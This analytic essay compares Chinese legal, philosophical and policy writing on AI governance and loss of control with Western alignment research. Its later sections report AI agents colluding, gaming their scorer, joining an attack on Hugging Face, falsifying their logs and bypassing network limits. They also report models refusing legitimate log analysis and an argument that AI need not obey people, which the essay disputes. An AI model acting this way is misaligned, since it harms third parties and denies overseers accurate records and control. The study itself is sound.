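Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, favors postponing a unified AI law but does not rule one out. He told *Legal Daily*, in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), that China should regulate particular fields first, because a general law might contain only vague principles. He said legislators should wait until they understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how well current rules work. But AI may keep changing faster than legislators can learn about it. Several experts who spoke to *Procuratorial Daily* mentioned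 the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easiest to control early, when nobody knows its effects, and hard to control once they are clear.

Dai Xin, of Peking University's law school, argues in the same interview for a framework law. It would name the values that everyone in the industry must consider, and set out which bodies decide which questions and by what procedures. Details could then change without a new law. Such a law would address Chen and Jiang's complaint that too many departments regulate AI at once. Liu Yanhong, of the China University of Political Science and Law, wants legislation to cover the whole chain from data to algorithms to content.

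In October 2026 Zhejiang University's law school and several of its institutes published a complete draft of a proposed AI law. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026) reports that scholars praised it for protecting users' rights while reducing duplicate compliance checks, approvals before launch and the burden on small companies.

Lin's case suggests one good reason to legislate. Ministries can require labels, registration and tests, but China's Legislation Law reserves the basic rules of civil law for the national legislature, so small, fast rules can't settle how A and B should share liability. The Supreme People's Court has filled some of the gap by interpreting existing law, but it can't create a new regulator or give a sandbox the legal authority to suspend someone's rights. A short law could do these things without regulating the whole of AI.

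The State Council and the legislature's Standing Committee returned to the subject in their legislative plans for 2026, both published on 11 May. The State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive" legislation for the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee listed such legislation as a preparatory project, which means officials should study and draft it, and legislators will consider it when the time seems right.

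On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, announced that China would speed up work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, alongside separate rules for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. China still had no unified national AI law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted. According to Phoenix New Media's *中国给AI装上"安全阀"* (2026), Wang also promised transition periods, sandboxes for different industries and regular reviews to remove outdated rules. Developers and operators would have to disclose security risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

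This plan is closer to Dai's framework than to the comprehensive law that Yao opposes, and it takes several tools from the supporters of agile governance. The disclosure duty could also help people like Lin if "incidents" included false statements about individuals. If it covered only cyberattacks and technical failures, she would still have to discover the story herself.

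## The philosophical view: human standing and loss of control

A court can make a company pay Lin because she can name a harm and the company that caused it. Philosophers write about people gradually losing the habit of thinking for themselves, a harm that rarely has a defendant. They usually raise this before asking whether AI might one day stop obeying anyone. That second question reached official documents mainly through computer scientists and regulators, and it appeared in the Party's theory journal in November 2026.

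### Subjectivity before rebellion

The Chinese word for subjectivity, *zhutixing* (主体性), comes from *zhuti*, the one who acts, as opposed to *keti*, the thing acted on. It does not suggest bias or private opinion, as the English word often does.

Suppose a hospital gives a doctor diagnostic software. In the first year she examines each patient and reaches her own diagnosis before comparing it with the software's. By the fifth year she reads the software's diagnosis first and signs it unless something looks odd. She has become the software's assistant, although it has no aims and has never acted against instructions.

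Philosophers can study the loss of subjectivity without assuming any breakthrough in AI, whereas an AI rebellion would require a machine with its own goals. Their Marxist training also draws them to the subject, because it teaches that people develop their abilities by working on the world. Yan Ruifeng's account of alienated thinking rests on this idea. It probably helps that the subject is politically safe.

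The two questions are connected, though. A hospital whose doctors can no longer diagnose will be slow to notice that its software has gone wrong, and will struggle to switch it off. *人工智能大模型*, a June 2023 essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, moves within a few paragraphs from whether people will sooner or later become the tools of large models, to whether some people might side with AI against others, and finally to whether AI might escape control completely.

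### Wang Xingfu on empowerment and dethronement

Wang Xingfu, who studies foreign Marxism at Fudan University, made the fullest early attempt to connect the two questions in *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问* (2023). He asks whether GPT empowers people or leads them to dethrone themselves (自我罢黜), that is, to lose their belief that they alone can speak and reason.

Wang Xingfu thinks earlier inventions, which took people into space and let them rearrange cells and atoms, changed the surroundings of human life but not thought itself. Since Leibniz, philosophers had tried to build artificial languages exact enough for machines to reason in, but those languages captured only the logical relations between statements. Natural language could express everything else, but machines could not handle its ambiguity until GPT. Wang Xingfu thinks civilisation has always rested on human brains communicating in natural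 language, so he concludes that a "post-human" civilisation has begun.

Some of his worries are more immediate. People who lose their work may lose the dignity that came from doing it independently. People who find chatbots easier company than humans may withdraw from other people, which would weaken marriage, religion and democratic politics. A model that answers like a close friend may offer only the illusion of a personality.

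Wang Xingfu uses a distinction from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger to explain why GPT disturbs people more than this list would suggest. Fear (怕) has an object, so a person can weigh what they stand to lose, while dread (畏) has no object. The doctor may fear for her job and look up the hospital's plans. She may feel something closer to dread when even the engineers cannot tell her how the software reached a diagnosis.

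Behind the dread he finds two problems, transparency and controllability. A model already has a memory of its own in its data and a kind of brain in its network, and with sensors and a robot's body it could act on the physical world. If it then outperformed people, he argues, there would be little point in debating whether it was conscious or counted as a subject. The important question would be whether people had made something that could completely escape their control. This is the essay's best argument, because it lets him take loss of control seriously without first settling what consciousness is.

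He is less convincing on the link between the two problems. He says nobody can guarantee that GPT will always obey, since nobody can explain how its abilities emerge. But doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, because they had seen its effects. The comparison also partly supports him, because experience with a drug covers only the kinds of patients who have taken it, and a model that keeps gaining abilities will keep meeting situations nobody has tested.

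Wang Xingfu draws remedies from Walter Benjamin and Andrew Feenberg. Benjamin, a German critic who died in 1940, wrote that people must cut a burning fuse before the spark reaches the dynamite. Wang Xingfu adds that progress depends on continuity, while disasters arrive without warning. Feenberg, a philosopher of technology, thinks people can contest and change a technology's design, and wants those who live with it to help plan, build and control it. In the hospital, doctors could insist that the software hide its diagnosis until they had entered their own, a small change that would considerably strengthen their subjectivity.

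Wang Xingfu says the choice between Feenberg's method and cutting the fuse depends on how one judges the situation, and admits he does not know whether GPT is near the critical point. He could have added that Feenberg's method takes time and assumes that people can correct their mistakes. It therefore suits harms like the doctor's, since she can practise diagnosis again, but would not suit a system that nobody could switch off. He also does not say who should cut the fuse, though in China it would almost certainly be the Party-state.

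### Can several kinds of intelligence live in harmony?

Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun, philosophers at Xiamen University, expect superintelligence to arrive and ask how people could live beside it. Their argument in *从单智慧体社会到多智慧体社会* (2023) has five main steps:

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that thinks and acts like a person, is impossible in principle.
2. Superintelligence is possible, and it could be conscious.
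3. Only two kinds of society can follow. In a "single-intelligence society", each new intelligent being destroys and replaces the last. In a "multi-intelligence society", several kinds live together and all of them can gain.
4. People would have no advantage in a fight with superintelligence, so they should aim for the multi-intelligence society.
5. To get there, they should accept that AI can have moral standing and give up the position that AI may only obey people.

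Wang Xiaoyang and Ma argue against AGI with a thought experiment. A virus threatens to kill everyone but spares dogs, so surgeons move human brains into dogs' bodies. Everything people thought they knew about the difference between humans and dogs would no longer hold, which Wang and Ma take to show that no necessary line separates the two. They say the same of human intelligence and AGI, and conclude that nobody can achieve AGI because nobody could distinguish it from the human intelligence it is modelled on.

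They compare this to the ancient puzzle about baldness, in which no exact number of hairs separates a bald man from the rest. But bald men still exist, and Wang Xiaoyang and Ma use this point to defend superintelligence, saying that people can recognise an obvious case without an exact boundary. A blurred boundary would make it hard to say when AGI had arrived, but would not stop anyone from building it.

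Their case for conscious machines relies on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by how it relates to inputs, other mental states and behaviour. Just as a mousetrap can be made of any material as long as it catches mice, a computer could in principle feel pain if one of its states played the role pain plays in humans. If functionalism is right, a machine could also have all the functions of a human mind, which would make it the AGI they have ruled out.

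Neither mistake matters much to the case for harmony, which requires only a very powerful AI and a reason for it to cooperate. To find that reason, they turn to evolution and game theory. They call the single-intelligence society zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, and the multi-intelligence society positive-sum, meaning both can gain. But they define the multi-intelligence society as mutually beneficial and never build a game to show why a superintelligence would join one.

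A simple game, with invented numbers, shows what is missing. Suppose a superintelligence gains 3 units a year by cooperating with people. It could instead seize everything, gain 5 units that year and get *p* units in every later year. If it values a unit next year at *d* times a unit now, with *d* between 0 and 1, cooperation pays when

*d* ≥ 2 / (5 − *p*).

If the break leaves the AI with 1 unit a year, *d* has to be at least 0.5. If it gets 2.5 units, *d* has to be at least 0.8. If it gets 3 units, as much as it got with people's help, no amount of patience makes cooperation worthwhile. In all three cases, cooperation could still produce the larger combined total, so a positive-sum situation is not enough to sustain it. People also need to keep something that the AI wants and cannot get without them. Both outcomes occur in evolution. Bees and flowers depend on each other, while many species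 died out after a stronger competitor arrived.

The two kinds of society also leave out the possibility that human and machine intelligence both survive but do not live in harmony. Wang Xiaoyang and Ma themselves mention the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people alive as a source of energy.

Wang Xiaoyang and Ma's argument about moral standing draws on the American philosopher John Searle's account of how people create statuses such as money or a presidency by declaring them. They say people acquired moral standing by declaring it, so a self-aware AI could do the same and would have that standing from the moment it came into being. But Searle's account, as they note, also requires a group to accept the declaration, so under that account an AI could not gain moral standing by its declaration alone.

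Their practical proposals are more cautious than the theory. They want legal limits on AI soon, independent review boards like those in medicine, and AI that has compassion for people. Compassion would solve the problem in the game, because a superintelligence that cared about people would not need to profit from them, but they do not explain how to instil it. They also recommend that people stop demanding obedience, without saying how to check first that the compassion is real. People who stopped too early might have no way to correct a mistake.

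### Zeng Yi's case for symbiosis

Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and head of a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance, argues for moving beyond human-centred principles, under which AI should serve human interests and remain subordinate to people. He proposes "harmonious symbiosis" (和谐共生) between people, AI and other forms of life.

In a 2023 statement included in Wasil and Durgin (2024), *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Zeng said that a future superintelligence might see people as people now see ants. He asked why a superintelligence should treat people kindly if people cannot treat other kinds of life kindly. He concluded that the main obstacle to coexistence lies in people, not in AI.

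If the reason for putting people first is that the most intelligent beings deserve priority, the principle protects people only until something more intelligent exists. They would then need a different principle, such as the idea that the strong owe consideration to the weak. People could hardly appeal to that idea after ignoring it for centuries, but unlike the appeal to mutual gain, it would give a superintelligence a reason to spare people who had nothing to offer it.

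The argument is strong as ethics, but as a prediction it depends on the superintelligence learning from people's conduct or caring whether they are consistent. Language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about how people treat animals. But people who were kind to every ant could still build a machine that was indifferent to ants and people, and developers in a society that kept factory farms might train a considerate one. Researchers could test the link by training otherwise identical models on texts that show kind or cruel treatment of animals, then comparing how the models treat weaker players in a simulated world.

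In January 2026 *People's Daily* published a conversation with Zeng on why the world was paying attention to superintelligence, so his interest in the subject has not made him an outsider.

### From scientists' warnings to official documents

Scientists had warned of these dangers earlier than most philosophers. Wasil and Durgin describe an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars worried about threats to human existence. In 2020 Fang Binxing, whom many call the father of China's internet filtering system, warned that AI systems defending a "right to survive" could fight people and bring disaster. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that if an intelligence explosion occurred (AI improving itself, or designing better AI, faster and faster), "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements acknowledging extreme risks, so their collection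 can't show how common such views were.

According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor and chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, argued in 2015 that nothing fundamental prevented a "superbrain", and that nobody knew whether it would be an angel or a devil. In 2021 he and six co-authors described three sources of danger in AGI: uninterpretable models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and uncontrollable machine "consciousness". He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He later said that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, not a blunter spear.

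Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University used "loss of control" in a more ordinary sense, to mean that neural networks, the technology behind today's models, were hard to direct and explain, not that they were resisting anyone. In 2022 he said people had expected to lose control of robots only when machines became about as intelligent as humans, but had "already lost control" while machines were still rudimentary.

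Some foreign readers suspect that Chinese experts say such things only to reassure foreigners, but Logogram points out that most of these remarks were made in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and often in speeches to entirely Chinese audiences. Some experts have also built organisations around the issue. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe how leading Chinese thinkers on AI founded their own safety institute.

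Official documents soon included similar scenarios. The table draws on Wasil and Durgin for the 2024 standard and on a Reuters story that The Straits Times carried in 2026, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, for the rest.

| Date | Document | What it says |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Security requirements from a national standards committee | Providers should be cautious about models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves |
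| September 2024 | First AI safety framework | Future AI might gain resources, replicate, become self-aware and compete with people for control |
| September 2025 | Second framework | AI might make a sudden "leap" in intelligence first; "preventing loss of control" becomes a principle |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | Developers should be able to block improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision |
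| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | AI should stay under human control, as his 2023 initiative already said |

The two frameworks are not binding, so a company would not break the law merely by ignoring them. The agent guidelines are more specific, but they list "operational loss of control" beside poisoned data and software flaws, so the term probably refers more often to an agent that deletes the wrong files than to one that seeks power.

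An expert commentary on the regulator's website went further than the 2025 framework, saying that the framework's new principle guarded against risks to human survival and development. Xi's speech, as translated in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, was less dramatic and asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to deal with "endogenous and derivative risks", meaning those that arise inside the technology and those that follow from its use. Wang Xiaoyang and Ma treat the expectation that AI should obey people as an outdated, human-centred attitude. None of these documents adopts that view, and the regulators treat obedience as the basic safety requirement.

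### The essay in *Qiushi*

In September 2026 Beijing dismissed the latest American warnings about extinction as "fearmongering", Thorbecke reported in The Straits Times, and the state newspaper *Global Times* called Anthropic's appeals to slow AI a "Cold War" tactic. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee, published an essay on the global governance of AI under the name Qing Yuan.

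The sentence that attracted attention comes in the essay's first part, after warnings about deepfakes, attacks on cities' water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan writes that, more alarmingly, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, but gives no example of these signs and names no model. Qing Yuan adds that during an intelligence explosion (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and that risks to human survival might even arise. The essay quotes Xi several times, but not in support of the claim that models show signs of escape.

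Most of the essay is about other problems. Qing Yuan complains that a few rich countries hold 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital, that international standards take years to negotiate, and that certain countries use export controls to divide the supply chain. The proposed remedies include shared safety technology, laws, monitoring, emergency plans, "red lines" and the usual call for human control. Because rival blocs distrust each other, Qing Yuan would begin with less sensitive work, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

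The essay does not call for a pause, slower development, inspections of the most advanced laboratories or limits on training. Qing Yuan also does not say what the red lines are. The proposals are reasonable for building trust, but better flood warnings would not help stop a frontier model from escaping control.

Matt Sheehan called the passage the strongest language on existential risk, or threats to humanity's survival, in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, includes his assessment and collects Chinese reactions. Some Chinese readers took *zhineng baofa* more loosely as an "intelligence burst", a rapid surge in what AI can do. The phrase allows that reading, but the rest of the sentence favours the stronger one, because a boom in AI products would not by itself produce machines with unexpected goals.

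It seems safer to read the essay as the journal's own view than as a change of policy. Its words are stronger than Xi's, but its recommendations closely follow his July speech. Sheehan's judgement is about the outlet as much as the language, because the commentary on the regulator's website had already mentioned human survival. *Qiushi* carries much more political weight, so scholars who want to write about extinction can now cite an authoritative text.

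*Qiushi*'s website republished the essay's first part as a separate item on 27 November, with the sentence about human survival unchanged. The item left out the remedies but linked to the full essay.

The warning also applies to Chinese companies. The Straits Times reports that in August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves itself, "a very plain idea". Recursive self-improvement is the process most likely to lead to an intelligence explosion, and Qing Yuan does not ask Chinese companies to stop pursuing it.

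## Where Chinese scholarship and Western alignment research disagree

Qing Yuan's warning about models that escape human constraints resembles warnings from American laboratories, but most Chinese writing on generative AI concerns jobs, monopoly, ideology and liability. Much of the apparent contrast between a Chinese focus on society and a Western focus on machines comes from comparing different professions. Alignment researchers are mostly computer scientists who study why a trained system does something its developers did not want. Marxist theorists and legal scholars study who gains from a system and who bears the consequences of its mistakes. Comparing American law reviews with papers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory would show the opposite contrast.

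### Fairer comparisons

The natural counterparts of Western alignment researchers in China are computer scientists. One of them, Gao Wen, co-wrote the 2021 paper that called catastrophe the default result of an intelligence explosion. According to Sheehan, Gao is also the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI. In October 2023 Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a paper that warned of human extinction and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Xue Lan, who did much to develop agile governance, was another co-author, so at least one leading Chinese social scientist has endorsed the strongest Western version of the argument.

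By 2024 research groups at top Chinese universities were publishing on alignment, often building on Western work. The main difference Sheehan noticed was that leading Chinese AI companies had published relatively little safety research, while American companies had published a good deal.

Chinese writing on power needs a different Western comparison. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) examines how artificial general intelligence could upset the balance between a government's power and its citizens' freedom. It warns that the state could become too strong or too weak, and both fears have Chinese equivalents. Western journalists also ask who profits from talk of danger. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes a critic of the idea of a US–China race who asks "who and what agendas does rivalry serve?" Many Chinese Marxists would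 ask the same question.

Four disagreements remain after these corrections, though people in the same country often take opposite sides.

### The system or its owner

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. An agent is a model that can use tools and take many steps without further instructions. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, each meant to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days.

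About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of those that first looked for a way to fool the program that scored them had tasks that were impossible to solve because of a mistake in the test. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. They also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

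METR's account covers only about a week and leaves out earlier incidents during training. There was too much material for three people to read, so the team had to give much of it to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

An alignment researcher would first point out that nobody told the agents to cooperate, attack a company or alter records. *OpenAI 智能体 Hugging Face 入侵事件观察* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, adds that OpenAI had trained the main model to work for long periods and to collaborate with other agents. The agents applied both skills to the wrong goal. On this reading, a state laboratory or a charity that used the same training would get similar behaviour, and the behaviour would be more dangerous in stronger models.

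The other reading focuses on the companies. In an August 2026 article for the *Economic Observer*, a Chinese business newspaper, Fang Yue argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were both racing to list on the stock market and had squeezed their budgets for isolated test environments, monitoring and outside audits. Fang also thought that publishing such incidents helped both companies advertise how capable their models were.

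OpenAI's next incident supports this reading better. On 20 September, one of its agents bypassed network restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot while trying to identify the author of a blog post. Luo Yidan (2026), in *OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, a commentary for The Beijing News, lists what went wrong inside the company. An alarm alerted staff within about 15 minutes, but the training run did not stop automatically, although the emergency plan required it to. Staff were unsure whether to pause it, and it continued for two and a half hours. The system that should have caught this kind of network traffic did not cover that training environment.

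These failures look like the result of haste, but that doesn't prove competition caused them. Fang gives no budget figures, and state organisations also neglect safety, as happened at the Soviet state-owned Chernobyl nuclear plant. Private companies have also paused work to their own disadvantage. OpenAI paused training twice in three months, and *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, reported in October that Anthropic had paused some of its own for weeks. Luo Yidan points out, however, that the same companies had just released new models and cut their prices.

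Few Chinese commentators blame only the owner. Fang also blames the models, arguing that developers teach them to cheat by rewarding only visible results. The Huxiu article dismisses talk of AI consciousness as science fiction, but it also says that blaming the incident on a badly configured test environment is an excuse. These are press articles, not scholarship, but they are closer to alignment research than most of the journal literature is.

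The two causes may also multiply each other. Suppose researchers could count how many agents in every 1,000 break out of a test, with these invented results:

| Model | Careful company | Hurried company |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 | 10 |
| Training for persistence | 8 | 90 |

A hurried company with the persistent model has 90 breakouts. It would have 8 if it became careful (91% fewer), or 10 if it kept hurrying but went back to ordinary training (89% fewer). Each side could therefore correctly claim to have found the cause of about nine-tenths of the problem.

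Results from the next generation of models would be more informative. If the careful company's figure rose from 8 to 60 with a stronger model, good management would no longer be enough, and the alignment researchers would have the better explanation. If it stayed near 8, better rules for companies could solve most of the problem.

Nobody has data on what would happen without competition between AI companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents like this one and let independent researchers study the worst, including how training produced the agents' motives. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, but those companies all compete with one another. Incident reports from a state-backed laboratory would help. Fang concedes that Chinese rules still need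 more detail on compulsory reporting of serious accidents involving agents with hacking abilities.

Solving the technical problem of alignment would not remove the Marxists' objection. A system that did exactly what its owner wanted could still help the owner dismiss workers, manipulate customers or keep rivals out of the market, and its obedience would make it more effective at each. Alignment researchers can reply that a system nobody controls would be dangerous even under the best owner. Both arguments can be true, and which problem to tackle first depends largely on how soon uncontrollable systems might arrive.

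### Whose values should a model follow?

Suppose a resident asks a chatbot to help write a strong open letter blaming the mayor for mishandling a flood. The company that runs the chatbot may not want to offend anyone, and the state may not want the letter written at all.

Alignment researchers mostly study a problem that comes before this conflict. They ask whether a model does what it appears to do or might, for example, deliberately write a weak letter while claiming to do its best. The strongest argument for starting there is that everyone needs the answer. A government that wants a model to respect socialist values and a company that wants it to respect liberal ones both need reliable training, because neither would get its way with a model that deceived it.

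A Chinese critic can reply that no model is neutral. The questionnaire study supports this, since even Chinese models answered more like Americans. The critic can then argue that talk of "human intent" can hide how a few companies choose which humans count, while the Chinese government at least publishes the values it requires.

That list shows the drawback of letting the state choose. Wasil and Durgin quote the 2024 security requirements in which China's cybersecurity standards committee defined content that violates core socialist values. The definition includes content that harms the nation's image or damages social stability, and a nervous company could easily apply either phrase to the resident's letter. Providers must also suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row, or five times in a day. The same document warns about models that deceive people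 or copy themselves, so its drafters put the resident's letter and deceptive models under one idea of *anquan*. Wasil and Durgin treat these restrictions on speech as one of the clearest differences between the Chinese and American discussions.

Companies also overrule users. After the July attack, according to Fang, Hugging Face asked OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to analyse the attackers' activity. The models refused because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to work through about 17,000 log entries. The refusals probably came from rules meant to protect the public, but they hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the attack.

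The case supports a third answer, letting users choose among models, but neither side is comfortable with it. A resident with an open model could get the letter written whatever the regulator thought, as long as the developer's value training allowed it. Many alignment researchers worry that once people have downloaded an open model, the developer cannot recall it or stop them from removing its safeguards.

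Both sides agree on the general language. In 2024 the UN General Assembly, including China and the United States, called for AI systems that respect human rights and are "human-centric". Zhang Bo, the Tsinghua computer scientist, has said that AI research needs people from law and ethics, and that they should first clarify what "moral" and "ethical" mean. Few alignment researchers would object, but the difficulty comes when someone has to apply this language to a specific case.

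An experiment could show how much is in dispute, though not who should decide it. Researchers could ask anonymous volunteers in both countries to rate the same answers to a thousand requests. If the volunteers agreed on nearly all the everyday requests, the dispute would shrink to a small group of political and moral subjects. The researchers could then compare the Chinese volunteers' ratings with the regulator's rules. If most of these volunteers approved of the flood letter and the rules forbade it, the rules would be protecting officials from citizens rather than Chinese values from foreign ones. The hardest part of the study might be convincing volunteers that their ratings were anonymous.

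### A strong state: safeguard or danger?

Bullock and colleagues borrow the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which free societies survive only while the power of the state and the power of society balance each other. AI could push a country out of the corridor towards a "despotic Leviathan" with far better tools for surveillance and control. It could also push a country towards an "absent Leviathan", if companies or other groups with powerful AI left the government unable to govern.

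Bullock and colleagues look for these changes in the decisions of individual officials, the structure of government offices and the ways citizens give feedback to those in power. As an example of the first, a government that orders 10,000 officials to evict families needs most of them to cooperate, and some will delay, make exceptions or leak the order to a newspaper. Software that issued the eviction notices would do none of this, so the government would become more efficient but lose an informal check on its power.

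Most Chinese scholars worry more about a state that is too weak than one that is too strong. By "technological Leviathan" they usually mean a company that has grown too strong for the state to control. Companies in a race cannot easily stop by themselves, because whoever stops first loses ground. The strongest argument for a powerful state is that it could stop them all at once.

Many Western researchers accept that argument. In 2023 scientists from both countries asked governments to preserve the ability to shut down any system that crossed an agreed red line, along with all its copies. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI laboratories asked the US government to help control the pace of automated AI research. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators in every leading company and said regulation was the most effective way to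 do it. Much of the opposition to regulation comes from other Americans. *Science and Technology Daily* cites Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who would leave matters to companies and the market, and David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers and thinks developers should be responsible for safety.

Governments also depend on companies for information. Luo Yidan reports that an OpenAI agent entered a system connected to Australia's public health insurance in June, and that the company did not tell the government until September. The prime minister called the timing unacceptable. A state with the legal power to inspect laboratories might have found out earlier.

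The weak point in the Chinese case is that a state strong enough to stop a laboratory could also use it. Ren Jiantao made this point before ChatGPT existed, and Wang and Ye's "Sciviathan" is a version of it, but most of the literature does not discuss it. One reason may be that readers do not demand it. openDemocracy's opinion article *China’s AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* suggests, as an impression, that ordinary Chinese people think less about concentrated power than many people in the West do. People in China also have less freedom to write about the state's power than about a company's.

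A state strong enough to restrain AI may also choose not to. Singer and Sheehan found that China has alternated between emphasizing control and emphasizing growth, depending partly on how far behind its leaders think the country is. The United States faces similar pressure. In September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China. Washington did restrict the distribution of two Anthropic models on national security grounds, but Fang notes that it acted case by case, without a stable law.

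The case for the state as a safeguard would be stronger if a Chinese regulator stopped a leading national company's training run because of a danger to the public, published its reasons and accepted the delay. To test the opposite fear, that the state is itself a danger, researchers could look for a case in which an outside body inspected how the police or a propaganda department used AI and forced a change. Bullock and colleagues want technology that protects privacy, real human oversight and new ways for citizens to take part. Chinese scholars also recommend human oversight, so the main disagreement is over whether anyone outside the state gets to do it.

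### How near is loss of control?

The best evidence for comparing Chinese and American views on extreme AI risks is Wasil and Durgin's 2024 collection of public statements. They searched for Chinese terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and gave priority to officials, senior academics and people likely to advise governments. For the American statements, they drew mainly on lawmakers and testimony to Congress.

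| Subject | From the Chinese material | From the American material |
|---|---|---|
| AI that protects itself | Fang Binxing: systems defending a "right to survive" could fight people | Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian: a system that has to preserve itself to reach its goal in effect has a goal of survival |
| Scale of the danger | Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua: perhaps better never to have discovered materials like uranium | Dario Amodei: some fear a threat "to humanity as a whole" |
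| What governments should watch | The 2024 standard: models that deceive, copy or modify themselves | Four senators: help with biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons |

The first two rows are close. The third shows a difference in emphasis, because the senators were thinking partly about foreign adversaries and terrorists.

The collection covers only people who took extreme risks seriously, and it contains little on when those risks might arise. Bengio told the US Senate in 2023 that loss of control could come "in as little as a few years". Chinese experts were already divided at a 2024 conference in Shanghai, where Gao Wen described artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for an urgent shift of research towards safety.

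The Western side is now at least as divided. According to Luo Yidan, Amodei predicted in September 2026 that stronger groups of agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain project, said talk of extinction was closer to science fiction than science. Yann LeCun, another American computer scientist, joked that Amodei had called GPT-2 too dangerous in 2019. The range of opinion within the United States is probably wider than the gap between the two countries' average positions.

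Chinese officials reacted to Amodei's essay with hostility. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) noted that similar American calls in June and July had drawn no official response. Amodei, however, also called for tighter controls on chip exports to China and criticised the Communist Party. The official replies were overwhelmingly about how he and others discussed China and only touched on whether AI should slow down, so they are poor evidence of what officials think about the risk itself.

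Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism rather than outright rejection among the wider group of Chinese engineers, journalists and policy advisers. Many doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work. Some influential advisers said privately that they were increasingly worried and interested in slowing development. The *Qiushi* essay appeared three days before Sheehan and Zhuang's article.

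State media went further in blaming motives. In the *Global Times* article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts said that Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused were both trying to contain China. If both positions are treated as evidence of the same intention, no American position could count against it. Even a self-interested warning can be correct. Luo Yidan handles this better by accepting that the accidents are real and the brakes necessary, while objecting to the leading companies setting the rules for everybody else.

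Beliefs about how far AI will go probably matter more than beliefs about motives. Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that American experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that human-level AI was coming. jacquesthibs now has the impression that Chinese AI companies are coming to expect human-level AI, but not superintelligence. Someone with that expectation can reasonably see AI as a powerful technology that good rules can manage, a view that would be unreasonable only if superintelligence were close. In September the Singapore news outlet CNA reported that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as such a technology.

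People also use "loss of control" to mean different things. In July the agents escaped the limits OpenAI had set, but most of the activity ended when their runs did, so people could still stop them. Another Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *OpenAI Agent越狱事件引发AI安全转型* (2026), stresses, fairly, that the models were in a test with weakened safeguards and that the incident did not amount to AGI out of control. But the agents also tried to falsify their own records, and people need accurate records to notice that something has gone wrong. An alignment researcher could see the incident as an early and incomplete loss of control.

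Forecasts about specific events would make the dispute easier to settle. Suppose a worried researcher gives a 40% chance, and a sceptic 5%, that before the end of 2027 some model will keep running for a week after its developer has tried to stop it. If this happens, a reader who began by thinking each equally likely to be right should think the worried researcher 89% likely to be right, because that researcher gave it eight times the chance. If it does not happen, that figure should fall only to 39%, because the worried researcher also thought it probably wouldn't. One clear case should therefore change people's minds much more than a period without one.

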